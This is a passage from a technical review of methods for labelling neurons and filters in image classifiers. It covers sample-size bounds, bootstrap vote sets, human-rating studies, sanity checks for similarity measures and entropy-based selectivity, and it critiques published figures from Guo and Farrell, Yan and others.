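|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | √(ln(2C/δ) / 2n) | 0.023 |
| AUROC | √(ln(2C/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)n) | 0.046 if half of the images have the attribute; 0.73 if 0.1% do |
| IoU | √(ln(2C/δ) / 2u) | 0.10 if u = 500 |

Here ρ is the share of images with the attribute, and u is the number of images in the union. (Yan and colleagues define u as a fraction of the dataset in one place, but the formula works only with a count.)

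*A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2004) gives the AUROC formula. If only ten images have the attribute, replacing one of them can change the AUROC by 0.1. By this bound, estimating AUROC takes at least four times as many images as estimating accuracy to the same precision, and about 1,000 times as many when one image in 1,000 has the attribute. An error of 0.73 is too large to be useful because AUROC values mostly lie between 0.5 and 1.

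For IoU, an error of 0.10 means that the chosen label could be 0.21 below the best, which is large compared with the black-throat unit's IoU of 0.36 in the earlier table. Network Dissection has far larger counts because it counts pixels, but neighbouring pixels are not independent draws, so the formula can't use the pixel count.

Yan and colleagues checked these rates by simulation. They drew 1,000 random datasets for a common attribute and 1,000 for a rare one, and recorded the error level that 95% of the datasets stayed below. The last three rows here follow from the probabilities they chose.

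| | Common attribute | Rare attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the attribute | 5% | 0.1% |
| Images that activate the unit | 5% | 5% |
| Images with both | 3% | 0.09% |
| True accuracy | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| True AUROC | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| True IoU | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Accuracy had the smallest error for both the common and the rare attribute. For the common attribute, AUROC had the next smallest error, and IoU and the two conditional probabilities had about equal errors. For the rare attribute, AUROC and P(active | attribute) had much larger errors than IoU and P(attribute | active). Of 10,000 images, only about 10 have the rare attribute, but 500 activate the unit.

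This is a poor reason to choose accuracy because accuracy and AUROC can both be high when a unit matches a rare attribute poorly. In the earlier example, 98% of the images that activate the unit lack the attribute, and only IoU reflects this. IoU is also the only one of the three that passes both of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks, which test whether a score falls when a label becomes too narrow or too broad. The guarantee for accuracy also doesn't rule out a useless label. If a unit is active on 1% of images, a label that applies to no image has an accuracy of 0.99, which is within 0.046 of a perfect label's accuracy of 1.

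The error of IoU on the rare attribute is small in absolute terms but large relative to the true value. With 10,000 images, the usual formula for proportions gives an error of around 0.012, while the true IoU is only 0.018.

In the other simulation, a unit had 1,000 candidate attributes with frequencies between 0.0001 and 0.1. Yan and colleagues picked the best-scoring attribute and measured how far its true similarity to the unit fell short of the highest among the candidates. The shortfall declined roughly as 1/√n for every measure, as the theory predicts, and was smallest for accuracy. They generated each attribute separately from the unit's activity. Real attributes such as "black crown" and "black head" overlap much more, so the chosen attribute could be the wrong name for the unit even when the shortfall is small.

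There is no simple formula for WPMI, but its error also fell at about this rate in further simulations. Yan and colleagues also ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. One unit's labels across these sizes were "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage". They judged from only a few examples that the labels became more accurate with more images.

### Letting resampled datasets vote

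The bounds describe the worst case. To see how much the label of a particular unit varies, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard method that imitates new samples by resampling the one we have:

1. Draw images from the probing dataset at random, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling method on the new dataset and record the label.
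3. Repeat this 100 times and count the votes for each label.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until they cover at least 95 votes.

If "black throat" gets 70 votes, "black crown" 20 and "black head" 6, the set contains all three. The procedure works with any labelling method and adds little computation, because the network processes each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect with 1,198 candidate labels, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

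On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave concrete and fairly stable labels. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but included some that Network Dissection missed. The abstract words may come from the list of candidate labels more than from the method, since Broden's labels name visible things. Yan and colleagues also compared three networks, including a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Base).

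| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the top label, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Votes for the top label, Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Labels needed to cover 90% of votes, CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| Labels needed to cover 90% of votes, Network Dissection | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

Even in the ResNet-50, resampling changes Network Dissection's label for an average unit about one time in five, and CLIP-Dissect's one time in three. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses where each attribute appears in the image, but the ConvNeXt results count against this as a general explanation.

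Vote shares measure how often each label scores highest, so they are not a filter-attribute distribution, even though they sum to one. If "blue head" always scores slightly higher than "black head", it gets all the votes, even though the filter responds to both. A near-even vote can mean either that the dataset is too small to show which attribute fits better or that the two fit almost equally well.

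### Checking the coverage theorem

Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. They assume that the right label is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other label's by at least Δ. A trial picks the right label if all errors are below Δ/2, so setting r(p/C) = Δ/2 gives the chance p that a single trial picks the wrong one.

The main text and the appendix print different versions of the result. For K trials, of which k vote for labels in the set, the main text gives

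P(right label in set) ≥ Σ (K choose i) p^i (1 − p)^(K−i), summed from i = 0 to K − k − 1.

The appendix has the same sum with p and 1 − p exchanged. Neither is quite what the argument supports. If the right label is outside the set, it has at most K − k votes, so at least k trials were wrong. The probability of coverage is therefore at least the probability of fewer than k wrong trials. This is the main text's sum, but with i running up to k − 1. For 100 trials and 95 votes, the three versions give:

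| Error rate p | Main text | Appendix | Sum up to k − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.942 |
| 0.99 | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.001 |

The main text's version is valid but far too cautious, because it counts only cases with at most four wrong trials. The appendix's version can't be right, because its guarantee improves as errors become more common. It uses the probability of *at most* a certain number of correct votes where the proof requires the probability of *at least* that number.

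The corrected calculation treats the 100 trials as independent, as if each used a fresh dataset, but they all resample the same one. If that dataset happens to favour the wrong label, most of the resamples will too. The calculated coverage is therefore suspiciously high. It is 94% even if nine trials out of ten are wrong, and with enough trials it would approach 100% for any error rate below 95%.

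Suppose that only two labels compete and the right one leads by one standard error, the typical error in the measured difference between them. A fresh dataset puts the wrong label first 16% of the time. A resample does so 24% of the time, because it adds its own error to that of the original dataset. In 100 independent trials, each with that 24% error rate, the chance that the right label gets five votes or fewer is below 10^−50. With resamples the chance is about 0.4%, because that is how often the original dataset puts the rival far enough ahead to win 95% of the votes. This failure rate is acceptable, but it is unrelated to the theorem's figure. The risk is greater with many close rivals, since the right label can lose votes to all of them.

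Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, prove that for rankings in general, the ordinary bootstrap misestimates the uncertainty of the ranks when the gaps between items are about as small as the errors, however large the sample. Their proof assumes separate data for each item, while attributes share photographs, but the problem has the same cause in both cases, because resamples vary around the observed dataset instead of the true values. They also show that much smaller resamples can fix the problem for exact ties, though not for every kind of near-tie.

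### How large the margin must be

The margin assumption is demanding too. For IoU with 500 images in the union and 1,000 attributes, p is below one only if the right label leads by more than about 0.17. At a lead of 0.20, p is 0.09. Near-synonyms such as "red cheek patch" and "red malar strip" will rarely differ by that much. Nobody can check the margin directly, because it is a difference between true similarities. By this bound, separating image-level IoUs of 0.060 and 0.058 would take a union of about 5.3 million images, and no number of images is enough if the margin is zero.

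We can avoid the assumption by keeping every label whose score is within 2r of the highest. With probability at least 1 − δ, no score is off by more than r, so the truly best label is among those we keep. Zrnic and Fithian extend their correction to this problem of identifying the true winner, and the correction allows any dependence between candidates. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) covers the case where several candidates may be equally good, so the target is a set. Keeping every label within 2r makes the list longer. For the black-throat unit with r = 0.10, we would have to keep every label with an IoU above about 0.15.

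### What resampling leaves out

Yan and colleagues define stability as getting the same label from different probing datasets. Resampling one dataset tests this only for datasets of the same kind. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues labelled 123 units of a scene classifier with Network Dissection, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal, both part of Broden. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

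A possible reason is that attributes are not equally common in the two collections. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Resampling keeps these frequencies nearly constant, so a unit can get 100 votes for "pool table" and still get a different label on other pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing with images that resemble the network's training data. For a bird classifier, CUB-200-2011 is closer to that data than Broden is.

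Statistical significance isn't enough to choose between labels either. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) chooses labels by AUROC and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the unit's activations were unrelated to the attribute. This helps to rule out chance matches, but "black throat" and "black crown" could easily both be significant. In a large dataset, even a useless label can be significant. With 10,000 images, half of which have the attribute, an AUROC of 0.52 has a p-value of about 0.0005. Testing many attributes also produces chance matches, since about 50 of 1,000 unrelated attributes will have p-values below 0.05.

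*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error from three other problems: the best available explanation may fit poorly, several explanations may fit equally well, or the measurement may not match the claim. More photographs reduce only estimation error. If a filter's best label has a true IoU of 0.05, more photographs would make the estimate of that value more precise but wouldn't make the label fit better.

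### What a full posterior would add

A posterior over complete descriptions of a filter could distinguish a filter that responds to several attributes from uncertainty about which attribute it responds to. For example, three hypotheses might be equally probable at first: the filter responds only to blue heads, only to black heads, or to both. Under each hypothesis, the filter fires with probability 0.8 when a bird has something it responds to and 0.1 otherwise.

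The filter fires on two birds whose heads are partly blue and partly black. All three hypotheses predict this equally well, so each keeps a probability of 1/3. The filter then fires on two birds with plain blue heads and two with plain black heads, which raises the probability of "both" to 0.97. If the activations are equal, Guo and Farrell's formula gives the two colours equal shares before and after the last four photographs. The posterior, unlike these shares, distinguishes the initial lack of evidence from the later evidence that the filter responds to both colours.

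The hypotheses could also include that none of the listed attributes fits, which the coverage theorem rules out from the start. But a posterior requires a model of how likely each activation is under each description, and similarity scores such as IoU don't provide one. The number of descriptions also grows quickly, since 1,000 attributes form 499,500 pairs. Bayesian regression avoids listing every description by estimating the weights of all attributes together.

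Such a posterior can be badly overconfident, because no phrase describes exactly what a filter computes. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, study the case where every candidate model is slightly wrong. When two models fit equally well, one of them gets a posterior probability near one as the data grow, and chance determines which, although ideally each would get one half.

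Their remedy is to compute the posterior on many resampled datasets and average the results. If the resamples are much smaller than the original dataset, though not too small, the average posterior probability of each of two equally good models does approach one half. For a dataset of N photographs, they suggest resamples of size N^0.95 by default (about 6,300 when N is 10,000) and a smaller size, such as N^0.75 (1,000), when the models are likely to be seriously wrong. Averaging this way lowers confidence somewhat when one of the models is exactly right, which is unlikely with filters.

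## Testing whether the labels are right

A label can be selected in every resample of the photographs and still be wrong, so checking it requires a test other than the score used to select it. Existing tests check three separate claims: that people think the label fits, that it predicts when the filter is active, and that the classifier uses the attribute. Guo and Farrell's evidence mostly concerns the first claim.

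### Locating body parts and matching captions

The first version of Guo and colleagues' preprint has no human ratings. They instead used the distributions for other tasks, reasoning that good results would suggest the distributions were accurate.

One task was to find an attribute in a photograph. The researchers added up the maps of all the filters, weighting each map by the probability of the attribute given that filter, and took the brightest point as the attribute's location. They counted how often this point fell near the right body part, using the positions marked in CUB-200-2011. The test covered the 50 most frequent attributes that belong to a marked part.

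| Distance allowed, as a share of the bird's size | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 3.1% | 12.6% | 28.3% |
| Equal weight for every filter | 8.5% | 28.1% | 47.5% |
| Filter-attribute distributions | 12.2% | 38.7% | 60.9% |

The random figures equal the areas of circles with these radii in a square of side one (π × 0.1² = 3.1%), so they probably come from a formula. Equal weights are a more useful comparison because they give the same point for every attribute. The distributions did better than equal weights by 3.7 to 13.4 percentage points, so they contain some information about where attributes are, even though the algorithm never uses positions. But the point was more than 0.1 away from the right part in 88% of cases. One cell of a 7 × 7 map is about 0.14 of the photograph wide, so meeting the strictest distance requires little more than picking the right cell.

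This test checks only the noun in each phrase. A black throat and a white throat are in the same place, so a method that got every body part right but every colour wrong would score as well as one that got both right.

Guo and colleagues also used the program to search for photographs by attribute. For a query such as "white head", it returned every photograph whose explanation sentence contained that phrase. They compared the results with the captions for the 50 most common attributes. The program returned 30.9% of the photographs with the attribute and 7.1% of those without it, so a photograph with the attribute was more than four times as likely to be returned.

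The paper also reports an "accuracy" of 27.9%. This can't be accuracy in the usual sense, which is a weighted average of the other two figures and so must lie between 30.9% and 92.9%. The number may be the share of returned photographs that have the attribute. That would fit if a typical query attribute occurred in about 8% of the photographs, which is plausible for common phrases.

The low recall is hard to interpret. Each sentence has room for only five attributes, and the network may not use an attribute that the bird has, in which case the sentence should omit it. Success is also hard to interpret, because a program could do well in this test by naming the species and listing its usual attributes, without using any information about the filters. The network identifies the species correctly in about four out of five photographs, and birds of one species mostly look alike.

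Guo and colleagues also compared the sentences with the captions using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many words and short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. The average was 0.415 for correctly classified photographs, 0.381 for misclassified ones and 0.409 overall. They had expected explanations of wrong answers to contain noisier features, but the difference is small and they give no margin of error. Misclassified photographs may also be harder to describe, because they are blurred or show unusual birds. They also report no baseline, and a sentence made of random common attributes would share words such as "beak", "crown" and "and" with the captions.

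The search and the BLEU comparison both use the captions as the standard, but the distributions also come from the captions. If caption writers rarely mention leg colour, the sentences will rarely mention it either, and neither score will drop as a result.

### Human ratings

For the later version, Guo and Farrell hired raters on Mechanical Turk. The raters saw a filter's top five attributes and the photographs that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. They selected the attributes present in most or all of the highlighted regions. Raters also judged the top five attributes behind individual decisions.

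| Share of attributes that raters accepted | Average | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 80.1% | 93.9% | 92.9% | 89.8% | 74.3% | 53.2% |
| Decisions | 75.8% | 89.2% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 66.4% | 51.9% |

(The five figures for filters actually average 80.8%.)

The ratings of the top three attributes are the best evidence for the method. The raters looked at highlighted regions, so they could reject "yellow feet" for a filter that was active on heads. One would expect an algorithm that ignores positions to make this kind of error, but evidently it rarely did. The fifth attribute is much less reliable, and the explanation sentences include it.

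The ratings lack a baseline. "Short beak" fits a large share of the birds in the collection, so raters would accept it for many filters even if the algorithm had chosen it at random. Bau and colleagues also had raters judge labels written by people, which gave a realistic upper limit of 91%. Guo and Farrell could have added a lower limit by mixing in common attributes chosen at random.

Raters accepted 76.3% of the attributes linked to decisions when the network was right and 73.8% when it was wrong. Guo and Farrell suggest that the network learns better features for its correct classifications. Distinguishing this 2.5-point gap from chance would take roughly 7,000 independent ratings, and they don't report how many they collected. Harder photographs could also explain the gap, as with BLEU.

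In a separate study, 41.5% of users preferred the sentences to heat maps and found them more helpful. This supports Guo and Farrell's conclusion that text can complement pictures, but it doesn't show that the sentences are correct, since people can prefer a wrong explanation.

### What ratings of top images measure

Oikarinen and colleagues show that 19 published evaluations share a common form, which they call NeuronEval. Each evaluation uses a measure such as IoU to compare two lists, one with the unit's activation on every image and one with the attribute's presence in every image. The evaluations differ in their measure, their images and whether they compare whole images or smaller pieces such as pixels. The attribute list also varies in its source, which can be raters, existing labels, a model or the prompts for generated images.

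In this framework, asking people to rate a unit's top images estimates P(attribute | active), so images below the cut-off don't affect the result. For example, the "pets" unit described earlier fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. People who saw only the top images could rate "animals" as a correct label, because they wouldn't see the animals that the unit doesn't fire on.

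| Label | P(attribute \| active) | P(active \| attribute) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The raters see only the dogs and the cat, so they have no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal". Seeing the bear, the monkey and the flamingo would let them decide between the two labels.

Guo and Farrell's raters were in the same position. Their 80.1% is the share of attributes for which they judged P(attribute | active) to be high, not a value of that probability, and it puts no limit on P(active | attribute). The black-throat unit in the two-by-two table would probably be rated highly in such a study, since 80% of the images that activate it show a black throat, yet it fails to activate for 60% of the birds with black throats. The ratings therefore support the claim that the top attributes are usually visible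 where the filter is most active, but not the stronger claim that the filter detects those attributes.

Many of the phrases have a counterpart among the 312 attributes in CUB-200-2011. For those phrases, Guo and Farrell could have computed the missing half, P(active | attribute), without hiring anyone.

### Testing the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues developed the "pets" example into two tests for measures. Both start from a unit's correct label and damage it.

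- The missing-labels test deletes the attribute from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds the attribute to random other images until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad.

A sound measure should give the damaged label a lower score. A measure passes if the score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in every test. Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 measures on real units from eight settings, with data including ImageNet, CUB-200-2011 and text, and on simulated units that match their attribute perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

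| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| P(attribute \| active) | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| P(active \| attribute) | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

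F1 is the harmonic mean of the two conditional probabilities, and AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots one against the other as the cut-off changes. These five are the only measures that pass. Two are borderline, including WPMI, whose result depends on its settings. The other 11 fail. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the AUROC in this table "inverse AUC". A version that swaps the roles of unit and attribute fails the extra-labels test instead.)

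Most of the failures come from rare attributes. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images have an attribute and a unit fires on exactly those 10.

| Label applies to | P(attribute \| active) | P(active \| attribute) | Accuracy | AUROC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right 10 images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 5 of them | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9997 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| All 10 and 10 others | 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

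Accuracy hardly changes because the unit and the label still agree on at least 9,990 images. If the attribute were common, the same damage would lower accuracy a lot. For units that fire on more than a tenth of the images, every measure except P(attribute | active) passes the extra-labels test.

This also explains why Yan and colleagues found that accuracy needs the fewest images for a reliable estimate. When attribute and activation are both rare, accuracy is close to 1 for almost any pair, so it varies little between samples. However, accuracy is also one of the two measures that Oikarinen and colleagues list as failing both tests.

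When a real label is too broad, the extra images it covers are related ones, as when "animal" adds bears and monkeys to "pet", rather than arbitrary pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real superclasses and got nearly the same results.

They stress that passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. In another experiment, they used units with known labels, most of them in final layers, and scored each measure on how consistently it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, with 0.88 out of 1, while P(attribute | active) scored only 0.67. P(active | attribute), which fails the missing-labels test, scored 0.80, almost the same as IoU, which passes both tests and scored 0.81. Cosine similarity scored 0.87, but adding a constant to a unit's activations can change the similarity considerably, even though it doesn't affect which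 images the unit prefers.

### Rating images at every level of activation

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a human study based on correlation, which requires raters to judge images on which the unit is weakly active or inactive as well as its top images. Judging a whole dataset would cost about $600 per label. They reduced this to $0.72 by using 90 images and two raters per label. They chose images likely to affect the correlation most, such as those where the unit is very active and a vision-language model detects the attribute, and then corrected for the uneven selection.

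Raters' mistakes matter much more in such a study than in a study of top images. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If an attribute occurs in 10 of 1,000 images, a rater with this error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings. With a prior of 0.01, two raters who both report the attribute give odds of

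(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.87 / 0.13)² = 0.45,

which is a probability of only 0.31. A third rater who agreed would raise it to 0.75.

The study tested five labelling methods on 100 units in each of two networks. The methods' average correlations between labels and activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect. The best method, at 0.19, was the only one that fits its labels to the whole range of activations and not just to the highest. It could have had an advantage because it uses the same vision-language model that supplied some of the priors, but it also came first with a fixed prior.

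These correlations can't be compared directly with Guo and Farrell's 80.1%. A yes-or-no label can't reach a correlation of 1 if the unit's activation varies among the images that have the attribute, and the remaining rater errors probably lower the correlation further. The networks and vocabularies were also different. A label can easily get a high rating on a unit's top images but have a low correlation overall. Even so, the low correlations suggest that single phrases leave most of the variation in these units unexplained.

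### Generated images

P(active | attribute) can also be estimated from new images of the attribute, as in CoSy, the generated-image test mentioned earlier. Kopf and colleagues report the AUROC and the difference between the unit's average activations on generated images and on ordinary photographs, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the photographs.

CoSy first tested its procedure on final-layer units in four networks, where the right label is the class name. The average AUROC was 0.98 or 0.99 for right labels and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random class names. The units were slightly more active on generated pictures than on real ones of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. CoSy can therefore separate a correct label from a completely unrelated one, but this test doesn't show whether it can make harder distinctions, such as between "black throat" and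 "black crown".

Every labelling method scored lower on the early layers of a ResNet-18. The labels there may be worse, but early layers also respond to edges and textures that are hard to put into words.

AUROC and the difference in averages both fail the missing-labels test, so CoSy tends to accept labels that are too narrow. For example, pictures of poodles would activate a unit that detects pets, so the label "poodle" would score close to 1. Oikarinen and colleagues trace the problem to the ordinary photographs, which the test counts as lacking the attribute even though some of them show it. When labels are missing in this way, they prefer measures that tolerate the gaps, but not as the only evidence.

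They suggest estimating P(active | attribute) from generated images and P(attribute | active) from human ratings, then combining the two into F1. For the black-throat unit, the values of 0.40 and 0.80 would give an F1 of 0.53. CoSy would supply the first probability and ratings like Guo and Farrell's the second, and each would catch errors that the other misses.

However, the generator must be able to draw the subject accurately. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that good generators may be lacking for medical and satellite images. Fine distinctions between birds could cause a similar problem, since a correct label would fail the test if the generator drew the wrong eye stripe.

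### Images from a web search

Concept induction uses a search engine in place of a generator. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to the 64 neurons in a late layer of a scene classifier:

1. Collect the images that activate a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and those that activate it to at most 20%.
2. Match the objects that annotators listed for each image with a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia.
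3. Use a program based on formal logic to find a category, or a combination of categories, that fits the strongly activating images and not the others.
4. Search Google Images for this label, download the results and set a fifth of them aside.
5. Confirm the label if at least 80% of the remaining images activate the neuron.
6. On the images set aside, use a Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, to check whether the neuron is more active than on images found with other labels.

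Steps 5 and 6 use only images that played no part in choosing the label. This protects the result from the winner's curse and tests the label on a different kind of picture. One neuron labelled "cross walk" fired on 165 of 186 search results, and most of those it missed were computer-generated.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the procedure with another dataset and network. It confirmed the labels of 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the Mann-Whitney test at p < 0.05. The three that failed were labelled "cars", "plant" and "field".

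The rule in step 5 is weak because, as Dalal and colleagues state, it ignores how often the neuron fires on other images. The rule would confirm any label for a neuron that fired on every image. The table shows how much this matters for four of the confirmed neurons. Its last column gives the weight of evidence that the neuron's firing provides for the attribute.

| Label | Fires on images of the label | Fires on other images | Weight of evidence |
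|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 96.2% | 24.6% | 1.4 |
| Crosswalk | 81.3% | 23.4% | 1.2 |
| Skyscraper | 100% | 66.9% | 0.4 |
| Fence | 98.8% | 77.9% | 0.2 |

On the scale described earlier, evidence becomes "substantial" at 1.15. The dishwasher and crosswalk neurons reach that threshold, but the fence neuron falls far short. If 1% of images showed a fence, about 1.3% of the images that activate this neuron would show one. Even a nearly useless label can pass the significance test, as this one did with p = 0.0006.

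A higher cut-off might improve the results. Any activation above zero seems to count as firing, but the fence neuron's median activation was 3.1 on fences and 1.6 on other images.

Counts of confirmed neurons also need some care, because several neurons can share a label. The 32 neurons have only 24 different labels, and six share the label "snowy mountain", which is one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise. Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 neurons with 19 in the earlier study, but that 19 is the number of distinct labels, which came from 20 neurons. Whether labels or neurons are counted also changes which method leads in the earlier study. Concept induction produced 19 distinct labels that passed both steps, compared with 12 for GPT-4, a language model that proposed labels from the same object lists. Counted by neurons, GPT-4 was ahead by 25 to 19.

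### Whether the classifier uses the attribute

All these tests compare labels with images or activations. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish explanations of what activates a unit from explanations of how it affects the network's output. NeuronEval covers only the first kind, which they consider perhaps its most significant limitation. For example, the label of the warbler filter with a weight of zero could pass every test above.

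The distinction matters most for the explanation sentences, which are claims about the network's reasons. Guo and Farrell's raters could judge only whether the attributes were visible, not whether the network had used them. The 75.8% figure therefore shows that the sentences mostly describe the bird correctly. A good explanation needs to do this, but an ordinary caption does it too.

A hypothetical case from Yan and colleagues shows that evidence for one of the three claims may not support the others. A network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and one of its neurons is labeled "lung opacity" but responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. Suppose this hospital treats most of the patients with opaque lungs. Doctors who looked at the neuron's top images would see opaque lungs and accept the label. The label would also predict the neuron's activation quite well if the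 test images came from the same mix of hospitals. Only a change to the images, such as erasing the markings and leaving the lungs alone, would reveal that the network doesn't rely on opacity.

The equivalent test for birds would be to recolour a crown and measure how much the species' score falls. If the sentences are right, changing a colour near the top of the list should usually lower the score more than changing one that isn't on the list.

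An easier control would not need edited photographs. Guo and Farrell computed filter-attribute distributions for a ResNet-18 at several stages of training, including the start, to study how selective its filters were. They could have asked raters to judge the top attributes from each stage. If raters accepted nearly as many attributes from the start of training as from the end, the high ratings would mostly reflect how common the phrases are, or what the network could already do, rather than what it had learned about birds.

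## How far filters share attributes and attributes share filters

A filter can respond to several attributes, and several filters can respond to the same attribute. Guo and Farrell measured both kinds of overlap in three trained networks and in the snapshots of ResNet-18 to see whether either kind is associated with better classification.

### Entropy and top-ten counts

To measure how many attributes a filter responds to, they use the entropy of its distribution:

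H = −Σ_t P(t | f) × log₂ P(t | f).

A filter's entropy, H, is zero when one attribute has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more attributes. A filter with four equally probable attributes has an entropy of 2 bits, and in general 2^H is the effective number of attributes. Guo and Farrell call a filter with low entropy selective.

An attribute's "concept sparseness" is the number of filters that have it among their ten most probable attributes. The name is confusing because a high number means that many filters share the attribute.

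Here are both measures for the four filters of the warbler example. With only three attributes, we count first places instead of top tens.

| | Yellow crown | Short beak | Black throat | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.6 |
| Filter 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.49 | 2.8 |
| Filter 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
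| Filters that rank it first | 1 | 1 | 2 | | |

Filter 2 is the most selective and filter 3 the least, and "black throat" is the most widely shared attribute.

Entropy is calculated from the probabilities of phrases, regardless of what the phrases mean. If half of the caption writers wrote "yellow cap" instead of "yellow crown", filter 1's probability of 0.8 would split into 0.4 and 0.4, and its entropy would rise to 1.72 bits. It would then look less selective than filter 3, although the filter hadn't changed.

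A filter can also have low entropy because it rarely fires. Suppose a filter fires on only ten photographs, which have nothing in common, and each photograph has ten phrases in its captions. The filter's probability is spread over at most 100 phrases, so its entropy is at most 6.6 bits. The maximum for 9,649 phrases is 13.2 bits, so this meaningless filter would look fairly selective.

### Three networks and one training run

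| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on birds | 73.2% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| Filters in the last layer | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Selectivity | Lowest | Highest | Between the two |
| Attributes represented | Fewest | More | Most |

Guo and Farrell conclude that better models generally have more selective filters and represent more attributes. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because ResNet-18 differs from the other two networks in its number of filters as well as its accuracy, and between the two networks of equal width, the more accurate one has less selective filters.

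The number of filters also limits how many attributes can appear. ResNet-18 has 512 filters, so its top-ten lists have 5,120 places, too few for all 9,649 phrases. Each of the larger networks has 20,480 places. A fairer comparison would draw 512 filters at random from each larger network and count the attributes in their lists.

Guo and Farrell also compared ResNet-18 before training and after 1, 2 and 50 passes through the photographs. It had fewer selective filters before training. They conclude that selectivity increases with training, but it didn't rise steadily once training had begun. The total number of attributes fell during training, while the number of filters per attribute rose.

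These last two findings are equivalent because the filters' top-ten lists have a fixed number of places. Halving the number of different attributes in the lists from 1,000 to 500 doubles the average number of filters per attribute from 5.1 to 10.2. Of the two larger networks, ResNet-152 represents more attributes than ResNet-50 in the same number of places, so each attribute appears in fewer filters on average. Higher accuracy therefore accompanies more sharing as a network trains, but less sharing when ResNet-152 is compared with ResNet-50.

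"Black crown" is among the top ten attributes for 179 filters, and "long neck" is next, with 149. Guo and Farrell don't say which network these counts come from. The 179 filters would be 35% of the filters in ResNet-18 but 9% of the filters in either larger network.

"Black crown" is also the most common attribute in the captions, and the formula favours common phrases. If it occurs in fewer than 37% of the photographs, a filter that was equally active on every photograph would rank it first, so a network of such filters would have "black crown" in every top ten. The count of 179 therefore suggests that most filters respond to something else strongly enough to keep it out of their top ten. Some of the 179 filters may just have weak preferences, so the count doesn't show that they all respond to black crowns.

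### Removing one filter at a time

Guo and Farrell measured the importance of each filter in the last convolutional layer by removing it, without retraining, and counting how many fewer photographs the network classified correctly. Most removals changed the count by at most about five, which would be less than 0.1% of the test set. The largest losses came from removing some of the least selective filters.

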